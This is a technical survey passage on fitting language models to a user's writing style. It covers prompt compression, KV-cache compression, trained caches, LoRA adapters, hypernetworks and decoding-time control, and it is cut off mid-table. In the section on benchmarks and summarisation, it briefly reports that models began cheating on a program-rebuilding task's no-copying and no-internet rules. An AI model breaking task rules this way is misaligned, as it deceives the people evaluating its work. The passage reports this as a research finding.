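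A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each of three old emails either accepts or declines a meeting. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely histories, and a later request will ask about one of the three emails at random. The compressor can store only one bit, a single yes or no:

- If it stores the answer for the first email, the model is right whenever the request is about that email and half the time otherwise, which makes 67%.
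- If it stores whichever answer is more common, the model is right about all three emails in two of the histories and about two of them in the other six. That makes (2 × 3 + 6 × 2) / 24 = 75%, and no other use of one bit does better.
- If it knows which email the request will be about, it stores that answer and the model is always right.

To be right about any email without knowing the request, the compressor needs all three bits.

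Nagle and colleagues also found that compressors do better when they use the request. They computed the exact limits of compression for short artificial prompts of zeros and ones, and most existing methods were far from them. Only their own method, which adapts LLMLingua-2 to use the request, beat the best possible compressor that works without it. But a compressor that uses the request has to run again for each one, which interferes with caching just as retrieval does.

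Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a general lower limit on errors. If a memory holds B bits, fewer than the answer requires, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

(H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂|𝒴|

Here H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer Y given the request Q, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. The formula applies whether the prompt is shortened by deleting words, compressing it into soft tokens or summarising it. It explains why the same text can be long enough to answer a yes-or-no question but far too short to reproduce an exact paragraph.

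A compressor that doesn't know the request can need far more extra bits than H(Q), the uncertainty about which request will come. Colaco and Lahjouji also give H(Q) as the number of extra bits needed, but with 200 emails in the example instead of three, H(Q) is only 7.6 bits, while a compressor that doesn't know the request needs 199 more bits than one that does.

### Why benchmarks can hide the loss

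Programs that let a model work for hours routinely use compression. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on three benchmarks of long research and programming tasks. Summarising early and often, rather than only a few times, made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when it had to summarise often.

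The summaries lost information that the scores didn't measure. In one benchmark, the model must rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and an original design. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep such constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The missing rules didn't explain why models started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first summary.

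Salle and colleagues argue that these benchmarks are forgiving because the goal never changes and the work is saved in files the model can reread. A user's instructions often exist only in the conversation. In 44 real programming sessions, the next summary lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Language models identified and judged these losses. The first judge put the overall loss at 19% and a second put it at 24.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

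A request about style is also an instruction about how to work. If a person tells an email assistant early in a long session never to open with "Dear", a later summary may well mention a planned Friday meeting but omit that instruction. A benchmark that checks only whether the meeting gets arranged would miss the omission.

### What happens to style

Token deletion seems badly suited to preserving style, because the easiest words to predict are often the function words that some authorship measures count. Chung and colleagues found that Selection-p kept nouns more often than verbs and removed most formatting, such as colons. But it kept pronouns and punctuation relatively often, so some signs of style remain.

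LLMLingua also keeps the emails that are hardest to predict, which are likely to be the person's least typical ones. Within those emails, it measures how predictable each segment is given the text before it. If the person always ends with "Cheers, M.", the phrase becomes predictable to the small model after a few emails, and LLMLingua deletes it from the rest. The more consistent a habit is, the more often it is removed, although the first few copies may survive.

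The large model then has to write full sentences from examples that contain few. It might fill in the missing words in its own default way or imitate the clipped text. The claim that token deletion harms the imitation of style is inferred from how these methods work, because the experiments above measured answers, labels and summaries, not likeness to an author. Soft tokens could in principle keep function words and punctuation, and LCLM training includes reproducing text exactly, but a good score on questions about a document doesn't show that soft tokens preserve an author's style.

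In theory, style should be easier to compress than facts, because a user could later ask about any of 200 meetings, but every reply draws on the same few writing habits. A compressor trained to preserve those habits could discard most of the content, whereas LLMLingua tends to keep the content and discard the habits.

For now, whole emails are a safer choice than compressed ones. A budget of 1,500 tokens can hold five complete emails or 50 compressed tenfold. Style imitation seems to improve little after about five examples, so the other 45 would probably add little, and deleting words may make the imitation worse. One could test this directly by giving a model each prompt and asking people who know the sender which replies sound more like them.

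## Can the memory a model keeps of a prompt be compressed?

The KV cache of the 200 old emails takes up 3.4 GB, compared with 0.24 MB for their text, so it can make sense to leave the text alone and shrink the cache. Unlike deleting words from the prompt, this lets the model read all of them. An entry's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so the entry for a sign-off may still carry information about the email above it after a program has dropped that email's other entries from the cache. However, the model has to read all 60,000 tokens at least once, and a smaller cache, like soft tokens, doesn't work with a service that accepts only text.

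### Fewer bits or fewer entries

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual compression methods into quantisation, eviction and merging.

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Suppose a group of numbers lies between −0.9 and 0.6. Two bits give four levels, here −0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and the program rounds each number to the nearest level, so 0.22 becomes 0.1. KIVI, a method from 2024, uses two bits per number instead of the usual 16. That would cut the emails' cache from 3.4 GB to about 0.43 GB, plus a little for storing each group's range. Even one bit per number would shrink the cache only by a factor of 16. But quantisation keeps every entry, so a program can combine it with methods that reduce the number of entries.

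Eviction drops entries that seem unimportant. H2O adds up the attention each token receives, then keeps the tokens with the highest totals and the most recent ones. SnapKV counts only attention from the end of the prompt, which normally contains the request, so the entries it keeps may not suit the next request. KVzip has the model repeat the text and keeps the entries the model relies on most to do this. Merging combines entries instead. KVMerger, for example, averages neighbouring entries that have similar keys.

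Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, compared several of these methods with their own, Attention Matching. Qwen3-4B answered 2,010 questions about research papers from caches that a program had shrunk without knowing the questions. The F1 score was 0.444 with the full cache and 0.104 without the paper:

| Method | 1% of cache kept | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
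| H2O, adapted | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.350 | 0.390 |
| KVMerger | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.303 | 0.356 |
| KVzip | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Attention Matching | 0.338 | 0.416 | 0.428 | 0.435 |

KVzip and Attention Matching scored almost as well as the full cache when they kept a fifth of it. When they kept a twentieth, KVzip lost half its score and Attention Matching lost very little. Merging scored worse than H2O at every size. A written summary a tenth as long as the paper scored 0.283, lower than all four methods did with a tenth of the cache.

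### Attention Matching

Attention Matching builds a small set of entries that affects later tokens in nearly the same way as the full set. The small set has to reproduce the weighted average of the old emails' values, and also the total weight they receive in competition with newer tokens, which Zweiger and colleagues call attention mass. For a query q, original keys K_j and values V_j, and new keys C_i, values U_i and biases β_i, the two conditions are

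Σ e^(q·K_j) V_j / Σ e^(q·K_j) ≈ Σ e^(q·C_i + β_i) U_i / Σ e^(q·C_i + β_i)

Σ e^(q·K_j) ≈ Σ e^(q·C_i + β_i)

For the emails, the sums over j have 60,000 terms and those over i might have 1,200. (The formulas leave out a constant that scales the scores.)

Suppose the emails had only three entries, with e^(q·K_j) equal to 4, 3 and 1, and the new message had a total of 2. The emails would get 8/10, or 80%, of the attention. If a program kept only the first entry, their share would fall to 4/6, or 67%. A bias of ln 2 doubles that entry's weight to 8, which restores the 80%, and replacing its value with (4V_1 + 3V_2 + V_3)/8 restores the average. This works exactly for one query only, because another query would weight the three entries differently. The method therefore looks for the best fit over many queries:

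1. The model reads the emails and then processes a second copy of them as if repeating them. The program records the queries from this pass. The slower versions add queries from a few practice conversations about the text.
2. The program picks which original keys to keep. It either takes those that received the most attention or adds keys step by step, each time choosing the one that best reduces the remaining error in attention mass.
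3. It calculates the biases by least squares, allowing no negative weights.
4. It calculates the new values by ordinary least squares.

None of the steps needs the repeated small adjustments that training involves. With Gemma-3-12B on one graphics processor, the steps took about 15 seconds in total for the fastest version and 12 minutes for the most accurate one. The test used 60,000 tokens of medical records, the same length as the 200 emails.

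The method also keeps more entries for some attention heads than for others, because many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and work nearly as well without distant entries. In tests that removed one component at a time, this uneven allocation mattered most.

How far the cache can shrink depends on the text. Zweiger and colleagues report 50-fold reductions with little loss on some datasets, but accuracy fell faster on the medical records, which are dense with detail. On 47 questions about long documents and code, Attention Matching got 61.7% right with 1% of the cache, compared with 72.3% for the full cache and 17.0% for KVzip. Each question counts for about two percentage points, so only the large gap between Attention Matching and KVzip is informative.

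### Preserving the model's predictions

High attention doesn't always mean that an entry matters. If ten old emails open with "Hi", all ten greetings may get attention when the model starts a reply, but dropping one of them would hardly change what it writes. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, therefore choose entries by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They try to minimise

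J = average over positions t of Σ p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

where p_t is the probability of each possible next token with the full cache, q_t is its probability with the smaller one, and the sum covers the possible tokens. Suppose the old emails raise the probability of "Hi" from 0.24 to 0.71, as in the earlier example with three greetings. Dropping every entry responsible for this would add a term of 0.47. Dropping an entry about last month's invoice would add almost nothing.

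Running the model again without each candidate entry would take too long, so Hwang and colleagues use numbers from the original pass to estimate how each attention output would change. They add up these changes across the layers and convert the total into changes in token scores. The estimate ignores any knock-on changes in later layers, but its rank correlation with the true change was 0.77, compared with 0.45 for SnapKV's attention scores. The program drops entries in batches and updates the estimate after each batch, because it may be safe to drop any one of ten greetings but not all ten.

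On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.2 with a full cache of 8,000 tokens. With three quarters of the entries removed, it scored 73.8 using this method and 63.7 using the best of five other methods. With nine tenths removed, the scores were 61.2 and 51.0. Choosing the entries took 1.7 seconds, and removing three quarters of them cut the time for the whole response from 8.9 seconds to 8.1.

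This objective seems well suited to style, because a shift from "Hi" to "Dear" counts as an error even if the reply contains the right facts. But the program measures the shift at only the last four positions of the prompt. If the prompt already includes the new message, those positions show what matters for this reply, but the program has to compress the cache again for the next one. If it doesn't, those positions belong to the last old email and may show little about how the person starts a reply. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the same behaviour for later requests.

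### Why serving software rarely benefits

Deleting 90% of the entries may free less than 90% of the memory. Widely used programs for serving open models, such as vLLM and SGLang, assume that all heads store entries for the same tokens, but methods such as KVzip keep different tokens in different heads and layers. According to Li and colleagues, whose LCLMs compress text into soft tokens, the software then has to leave the dropped entries in place and ignore them, which loses the savings in memory and speed.

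Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 4 KV heads each, or 112 heads in all. If each head kept a random tenth of the tokens, all 112 would drop a given token with probability 0.9^112, or about 0.0007%. On average, fewer than one of the 60,000 tokens would be dropped by every head. Real heads overlap more than this in the tokens they keep, but they would have to keep almost exactly the same tokens for the saving to approach 90%.

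Hwang and colleagues' method drops the same tokens for all heads in a layer, which removes part of the problem, though layers can still differ. Another solution is to pack each head's entries one after another, however many there are. Zweiger and colleagues note that some attention software already supports this, but say that building their method into serving programs would take significant work. Soft tokens avoid the difficulty because the model processes them like ordinary tokens.

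### Cartridges

A program can also train a small cache. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, do this separately for each text. Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the text itself. It memorised the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. Their solution, called self-study, would work as follows for the emails:

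1. The program picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens, or about 2 to 13 emails, and one of several general instructions, such as asking a question about the passage or requesting a summary.
2. With the passage in its prompt, the model writes a message in response to the instruction and then answers that message. The program collects many thousands of these practice conversations.
3. The program creates a cache with a fixed number of entries, copied at first from the beginning of the text. Starting from random numbers works much worse, with 29.9% accuracy on medical records instead of 55.3%.
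4. At every position in a conversation, the program compares two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the model with the passage in its prompt and one from the same model with only the small cache. It adjusts the cache's keys and values to bring the second set closer to the first. The model's own parameters don't change.

On average, these caches matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Memory use fell about 10-fold for medical records and up to 100-fold for research papers. Every head has the same number of entries, so existing software can load a trained cache like any other stored prompt. Two caches, such as one for emails to clients and one for emails to friends, also work when placed end to end, without further training.

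The disadvantage of Cartridges is that each text needs its own training, which took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, or four processor-hours, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Attention Matching did better than Cartridges at a 50-fold reduction on another test and was about 100 times faster, although more training might have improved the Cartridges. At a 100-fold reduction, Cartridges did better on the medical records.

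### When the request has nothing to do with the text

Models can usually ignore most of an irrelevant text in their prompt, but Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that this is much harder when the text is stored in a trained cache. With a cache of medical records loaded, Qwen3-4B was asked about the Dalai Lama's year of birth. It quoted a sentence that was not in the records and gave the wrong year. When asked for a short biography of "John Doe", it described a patient with pancreatic cancer. The biography still passed the automatic check, which tested only things like the absence of commas.

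Models with Cartridges were also less likely to respond that information was missing. When asked about a different document from the one in memory, they did so in at most 10% of cases, compared with 36% to 98% for models with the full text, no text or a cache reduced by eviction. Longer training didn't help, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant material didn't help reliably.

Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen little sign of this interference. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the trained cache grew. Laguna and colleagues ran broader tests, which included checking whether models followed instructions and whether their explanations referred to the stored text. They attribute the problem to the practice conversations, which are all about that text, so the cache is never trained to leave unrelated answers unaffected. Attention Matching also caused some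 interference, but less.

They propose two repairs:

- **Data mixing** adds general requests to the practice conversations and trains the cache to leave the model's normal answers to them unchanged. Making these 5% of the training material removed much of the damage at little or no cost to questions about the text. Even 1% helped.
- **A router** compares each request with ten similar practice questions and loads the cache only if they are close enough. It made the right choice more than 90% of the time. When it loads the cache, the model has to read the request a second time.

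Both repairs fit personal style poorly. Nearly every reply should use the writing habits in the old emails but few of their facts, and a router can only load both or neither. Mixing unrelated requests into the training data could teach the model to answer messages on new subjects in its default voice, because those messages resemble the unrelated requests. A better approach is probably to have the model write practice replies on many new subjects with the old emails in its prompt, then train the cache to reproduce those replies.

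### Does an adapter add anything to a small cache?

Zuo and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter per document on questions and answers that the model had written about it. They tested each adapter while removing more and more of the document's cache. With most of the cache in place, the adapter added little and sometimes did harm. With the whole cache removed, it raised ROUGE-L by about 13 points on stories and 15 to 21 points on medical records. With 99% removed, which left 110 to 160 tokens, the adapter gave about half of this gain.

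The adapter usually worked best when the unmodified model read the document and the adapter was active only for the answer. Users with personal adapters might then be able to share the cache of a company's general instructions again.

The adapters' training data also affected their scores. Without the document's cache, adapters trained on questions and answers scored 0.19 to 0.26, while those trained only on the document's text did hardly better than no adapter. Including the document in the training prompts lowered the score to between 0.11 and 0.13, probably because the model could look up the answers instead of storing them. Putting other old emails in the training prompts could therefore weaken an adapter trained on replies.

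At equal size, a trained cache may store a document better than an adapter. In a translation test by Eyuboglu and colleagues, a cache of about 0.6 GB beat a LoRA adapter by 4.5 points. Large adapters also harmed general knowledge more than caches did, lowering MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 45.3%. But these adapters were 30 to 200 times as large as a 5 MB personal adapter, so the results are weak evidence about small ones.

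### Storing a compressed cache for each user

For the 200 emails and Qwen2.5-7B, the options compare roughly as follows. The times are for one graphics processor and come from different models and hardware:

| Form | One user | A million users | Time to produce for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3,440 MB | 3,440 TB | 4 seconds |
| Two bits per number | 430 MB | 430 TB | seconds |
| Eviction, 10% kept | 344 MB | 344 TB | seconds |
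| Cartridge, 38.6 times smaller | 89 MB | 89 TB | 4 hours |
| Attention Matching, 50 times smaller | 69 MB | 69 TB | 15 seconds to 12 minutes |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | 5 MB | 5 TB | seconds to about 20 minutes |

Attention Matching looks the most practical of the compressed caches. With it, a processor with 65 GB of free memory could hold about 940 users' histories instead of 18. Its fastest version would take about 4,200 processor-hours to compress the histories of a million users, compared with 4 million processor-hours for Cartridges.

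A cache takes so much longer to train than an adapter mainly because it learns from more text. Laguna and colleagues used about 131,000 practice questions and answers for a text of roughly 100,000 tokens, while three passes through the person's emails make 600 examples. Each training token takes about the same amount of computation in both cases, since both require running the whole model forwards and backwards. Training a cache on the 200 real replies would therefore take about as long as training an adapter on them. To be as small as the adapter, the cache could have only 88 entries.

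These experiments tested questions about documents, translation, retrieval, instruction following and maths, but none tested whether a model could write like a particular person. Attention Matching might preserve style fairly well, because most of the queries it uses come from repeating the text word for word, including greetings and punctuation. But these methods are mostly designed to reproduce what the model does with the full emails in its prompt, and prompting captures only part of a person's style. A 69 MB cache can also hold four uncompressed emails, nearly as many as seem useful for style, so compressing all 200 may add little except access to their facts.

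Updating a compressed cache is easier than updating a trained one. Attention Matching can process a long text in separate pieces, so a program could compress each month's emails and add the result to the existing cache. Deleting an email is harder if the model processed all the emails together, because later entries in the cache may still contain information from it. If the model processes each month separately, only the deleted email's month needs redoing, but Zweiger and colleagues found that this approach reproduces the full cache's behaviour less faithfully.

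## Can a user's examples be turned into parameters without a training run?

A 5 MB adapter takes up far less memory than even a strongly compressed cache of the 200 emails, but it normally requires a training run for each user. With a hypernetwork, a provider does most of the training in advance, on many users, and can then turn a new user's texts into an adapter in about a second. Some hypernetworks learn from what users wrote, while others learn to reproduce the result of a slower procedure called context distillation.

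### Context distillation

Context distillation, which dates from 2021, trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would have with one. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition. The same model is both teacher and student. The teacher answers many incoming messages with the old emails in its prompt. The student receives only the messages, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

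With c for the old emails, x for a message and Δ for the change to the parameters, training minimises the average over messages of

Σ p_θ(y | c, x) ln [ p_θ(y | c, x) / p_(θ+Δ)(y | x) ]

where the sum covers the possible answers y. Cartridges use the same comparison but store the result in a small cache.

As with a compressed cache, the student can at best match the prompted model, whereas fine-tuning on the real replies has no such ceiling.

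Distillation is also slow. Charakorn and colleagues tested it on 100 short passages. With 100 invented questions per passage, it took more than ten minutes per passage, and the model reached only 65% of the score it got when the passage was in the prompt. Training on the real test question took nine seconds and reached 99%, but a user's question isn't available in advance.

### Profile-to-PEFT

Tan and colleagues designed Profile-to-PEFT (2025) to replace OPPU's separate training run for each user. For the email writer, it would work as follows:

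1. The base model writes a summary of the person's habits, and a search program adds the two old emails most relevant to the request.
2. An embedding model turns this text into a single vector.
3. The program joins that vector to two learned vectors. One identifies a layer of the base model, and the other identifies the query or value matrix in that layer.
4. The hypernetwork turns the result into a list of numbers, which the program reshapes into the thin matrices A and B for that position.
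5. The program does this for all positions at once and attaches the adapter to the base model.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the hypernetwork produces 56 pairs of matrices, which together are the same size as an ordinary trained adapter.

To train the hypernetwork H, the program generates an adapter from each training user's earlier texts and tests it on their later ones:

training loss = average over users of loss(θ + H(earlier texts), later texts)

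Only the hypernetwork and its learned vectors change. The target is what users really wrote, so this isn't context distillation.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on users who were not in the training data. One test group was a representative sample. The other, here called unfamiliar users, contained those whose profiles were least like the training users'. These are the averages:

| Method | Labels (accuracy) | Writing (ROUGE-1) | Writing, unfamiliar users (ROUGE-1) | Time per request |
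|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.294 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 0.507 | 0.301 | 0.319 | 45 ms |
| Written profile and two retrieved items | 0.565 | 0.312 | 0.329 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.334 | 462 ms |
| One adapter per user (OPPU) | 0.568 | 0.301 | 0.305 | 36 ms |
| Generated adapter | 0.580 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 40 ms |

The generated adapter has the best averages for the representative sample and responds almost twelve times as fast as the model with the full history. Its 40 ms response time can't include making the adapter, because that took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20.4 seconds for OPPU's training. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so the method takes less total time than OPPU only after roughly 1,450 users.

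The averages hide large differences between writing tasks. This table compares the generated adapter's ROUGE-1 scores with the best other method on each task:

| Task | Generated adapter | Best alternative | Generated adapter, unfamiliar users | Best alternative, unfamiliar users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.160 | 0.167 (OPPU) | 0.210 | 0.200 (OPPU) |
| Paper titles | 0.490 | 0.474 (retrieval) | 0.481 | 0.495 (full history) |
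| Tweets | 0.442 | 0.407 (full history) | 0.473 | 0.479 (full history) |
| Abstracts | 0.314 | 0.341 (OPPU) | 0.301 | 0.326 (OPPU) |
| Reddit posts | 0.284 | 0.292 (profile) | 0.284 | 0.287 (profile) |
| Reviews | 0.247 | 0.308 (profile) | 0.220 | 0.292 (profile) |

The generated adapter lost on all three tasks with longer texts, which are the most similar to emails. On Reddit posts, it did no better than the model without personalisation (0.283 and 0.284). Its lead in the average comes from tweets. Without them, it and the written profile both average 0.299. For unfamiliar users, it had the best score only on headlines.

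The results were also mixed on labelling tasks. The generated adapter was best at movie tags for both groups. OPPU was clearly better at star ratings, with a mean error of 0.281 compared with 0.383 for the representative sample, and 0.198 compared with 0.258 for unfamiliar users.

The variety of training users mattered more than their number. Performance hardly changed when Tan and colleagues trained on all the available users instead of 20% of them. Drawing users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 raised the classification F1 score on unfamiliar users from about 0.51 to 0.56. A hypernetwork for emails would therefore need training users who write in many different ways.

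### How much of the gain is personal?

A hypernetwork also learns the task itself, such as how reviewers usually write. To separate this from personalisation, Tan and colleagues replaced the profiles of unfamiliar users with random or shuffled ones. The average writing score fell from 0.326 to 0.304 with random profiles and 0.307 with shuffled ones, while the model without personalisation scored 0.294. Roughly 30–40% of the gain therefore didn't depend on having the right profile. With a smaller base model of 3 billion parameters, a single adapter for all users scored 0.314 on the representative sample, slightly higher than the generated adapters, which scored 0.312.

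Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROTTT*, found even less personalisation when they trained Profile-to-PEFT for a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. When predicting which arguments would change a person's mind, the generated adapters had an AUC of 0.570 with the person's data and 0.571 without. Their mean error on star ratings was 1.22 with the data and 1.24 without. This doesn't refute the original results, because Park and colleagues used a much smaller model and different training data, and were testing a rival to their own method, but it does show that a generated adapter's good score can depend very little on the user's data.

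The method's input may explain its weakness on long texts. The average writing score for unfamiliar users was 0.313 with only the written summary as input and 0.298 with only retrieved texts. The hypernetwork relies mainly on the base model's written summary of a user's habits, which it receives as a single vector. That vector probably contains little information about the user's punctuation or choice of small words.

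### Google's study for phones

Augenstein and colleagues designed a hypernetwork for phones that takes the user's texts directly as input. The provider does all the training once for all users, which typically took several hours on 32 to 128 processors in their experiments. The phone then runs the hypernetwork once per user on some examples to produce an adapter, and uses that adapter with a short prompt for every request.

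To save space, the phone's own language model also serves as the encoder. It reads the examples with a small adapter of its own, and the program averages the outputs into one vector. A separate small network then produces each thin matrix of the user's adapter. This network has a middle layer of 16 numbers, which determine how to mix 16 learned matrices. For Gemma 3 1B at rank 4, this setup adds 14 million parameters to the phone's 1 billion. The phone can delete the added parameters once it has the user's adapter, which has 0.6 million.

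Training first teaches the encoder to give different users different vectors. The whole hypernetwork then learns from users' real texts and, through distillation, from a teacher whose prompt contains examples by the same user. The teacher is the same base model with an adapter that makes it better at using such examples. Because the users change throughout training, the hypernetwork has to learn a general mapping from examples to adapters.

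In the tests, each method had up to eight examples per user. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 1B with rank-32 adapters. The percentages are the share of users who got a better score than with one adapter for everybody:

| Method | Reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everybody | 0.334 | 0.269 | 0.419 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.338 (61%) | 0.267 (41%) | 0.417 (48%) |
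| Adapter trained for each user | 0.335 (56%) | 0.269 (50%) | 0.419 (49%) |
| Generated adapter | 0.348 (87%) | 0.282 (83%) | 0.423 (53%) |

The differences are small, but most users benefited on the two tasks with longer texts. The gain also depended on using each user's own examples. When Augenstein and colleagues generated each adapter from another user's examples, the score on reviews fell from 0.348 to 0.331, below that of the shared adapter. Most studies of personal adapters lack this control.

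The comparison is weaker evidence about training an adapter on 200 emails, because each user's training consisted of only two updates on eight examples. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this puts training at a disadvantage, but they consider so little data typical of phones.

On reviews, the generated adapters assigned slightly lower probability to the users' real texts than the shared adapter did, with an average loss of 2.839 compared with 2.833. Putting examples in the prompt lowered the loss to 2.786. This ranking differs from the one based on word overlap, and the study did not use human readers or authorship measures to determine which method imitated the users more closely.

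Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to work poorly for people who write unlike any of the training users, and think only fine-tuning would help such people much. This is a serious limitation for personal style. If each matrix is a mix of 16 learned ones, the hypernetwork can combine habits from its training data, but it probably can't represent a very unusual one.

### What survives when a document becomes an adapter?

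Other hypernetworks turn whole documents into adapters, and researchers test whether the model can then answer questions without the text. In Doc-to-LoRA, the base model reads the document in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. The hypernetwork uses the internal vectors from each layer to make a rank-8 adapter for each chunk, and the program joins these into one adapter of higher rank. The 200 emails would make eight chunks and so a rank-64 adapter.

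Doc-to-LoRA was trained to do context distillation on a large collection of texts, with about ten questions for each. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it reached 82.5% of the score achieved with the passage in the prompt, and it made each adapter in under a second. In a simpler test, it could store a four-digit number hidden in up to 40,000 tokens of filler, five times as many as the base model could process at once.

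In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained their hypernetwork to make adapters that let the model reproduce or complete a text. They then trained it on question answering. On one set of questions, the model's average F1 score was 55.6 with generated adapters, 69.4 with the text in the prompt and 23.2 with neither. Fine-tuning the model on each text gave a score of 33.0 and took 29 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for generating an adapter.

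The loss was much larger for longer texts. On SQuAD, SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 37.5 when other passages were added to bring the text to about 2,000 tokens, while the score of a model with the text in its prompt fell only from 86.8 to 84.9. On five sets of questions, a version for long documents kept 16% to 34% of the benefit of having the text in the prompt, but it kept 85% on meeting summaries. Some of the gain on summaries may come from learning what such summaries usually look like, but the pattern suggests that the parameters preserve the gist of a text better than its details.

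Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same base model and data as their own system, CLIK. When the prompt asked for only the answer, the F1 scores were:

| Source of the information | SQuAD | HotpotQA (combining several facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| SHINE adapter | 35.2 | 22.2 |
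| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| None | 15.1 | 20.7 |

Doc-to-LoRA's answers on SQuAD contained 79% of the words in the correct answers, but only 20% of the words it wrote were correct. The adapter had stored much of the information, but the model no longer followed the instruction to give a short answer. The original Doc-to-LoRA did better partly because its training data included SQuAD. An email assistant with a similar failure could get the facts right but write more than the two sentences the user asked for.

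Zhong and colleagues also found that, in each layer, most of the variation between texts was in one of the two thin matrices for a single weight matrix. A version that generated only that thin matrix and shared the rest across texts needed 1.5 million numbers per text instead of 21 million, and still scored 44.2 on SQuAD.

These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. They first trained a shared hypernetwork on five small models. They then added new input and output layers for the large model and trained the whole hypernetwork for about three days on 64 processors.

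The test measured how often the model's most probable next token matched the actual one in an unseen document. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the two matched 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without. The program supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so these figures don't measure how much of a document the model could reproduce on its own. If errors were independent, the model with the adapter would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time.

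Most of the advantage disappeared at 8,192 tokens, and at 16,384 the adapter made predictions much worse than they were without it. The hypernetwork was trained only on documents of up to 4,096 tokens. That is too short for 200 emails but enough for 13, which may be plenty for style. But predicting the exact words of old emails is different from writing new ones in the same style, and neither Devine and colleagues nor the other document systems' developers tested whether their systems could imitate an author.

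### A few training steps at the time of use

ProTTT, the method that Park and colleagues propose, still trains on each user's texts, but only for a few seconds. It uses test-time training, which updates some of a model's parameters on the material it is about to work with. The user's memory is a small adapter of 1.06 million parameters. All users start from the same values, and the program goes through the user's texts in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, making one update per chunk:

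new memory = old memory − step size × gradient of the loss on the chunk

Six emails fit in a chunk, so 200 emails would take 34 updates.

The starting values make so few updates useful. During development, the program updates the memory on a training user's history, then has the model describe that user without seeing the history. It works backwards through all the updates to find starting values that would have led to a better description. With this preparation, the AUC for predicting persuasive arguments was 0.624, compared with 0.501 for the same updates without it (no better than guessing) and 0.475 for the full history in the prompt.

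Much of this gain came from the user's history, because the prepared memory scored only 0.518 without it. Building the memory took 2.8 seconds per user. Each request then took 26 ms, compared with 274 ms for the full history. Adding a new email takes only another update, without rereading the old ones.

The memory preserved precise facts poorly. On multiple-choice questions about why a user's preferences had changed, the model answered 28% correctly with the memory and 44% with no information about the user. The memory also lowered accuracy on general exam questions from 47.4% to 43.2%, and 7% of ordinary replies ran on to the length limit. Reducing the memory's influence to three quarters raised exam accuracy to 45.7% and lowered the share of replies that ran on to 1%.

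Park and colleagues did not test writing style, and their base models had at most about 1 billion parameters. For style, the starting values would probably have to come from a different task, such as predicting a user's later emails instead of describing the user. This approach might suit unusual writers better than a hypernetwork would, because the updates come from the person's own texts and aren't limited to mixing patterns learned from other people.

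## How can style be controlled while the text is being generated?

Hypernetworks and test-time training change the model's parameters before it starts a reply. A program can also control style during the reply, without changing the parameters. At each step, it can adjust the scores of the possible next tokens or the internal activations that lead to those scores. Both adjustments have a strength setting, so the email writer could make each reply sound more or less like them.

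### Amplifying the effect of the old emails

Suppose a model without the old emails opens its reply with "Hi" with a probability of 0.3, "Dear" with 0.6 and something else with 0.1. With the emails in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The emails have doubled the probability of "Hi" and halved that of "Dear". Score contrast multiplies this effect by a strength α. The new score of each token t is

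log p(t | x) + α [log p(t | x, H) − log p(t | x)]

and softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. At α = 0 the model ignores the emails, and at α = 1 it behaves like the ordinary prompted model. At α = 2 the effect of the emails applies twice. "Hi" gets a weight of 0.3 × 2² = 1.2, "Dear" gets 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, and the other openings keep 0.1. Dividing by the total of 1.45 gives the probabilities:

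| α | "Hi" | "Dear" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
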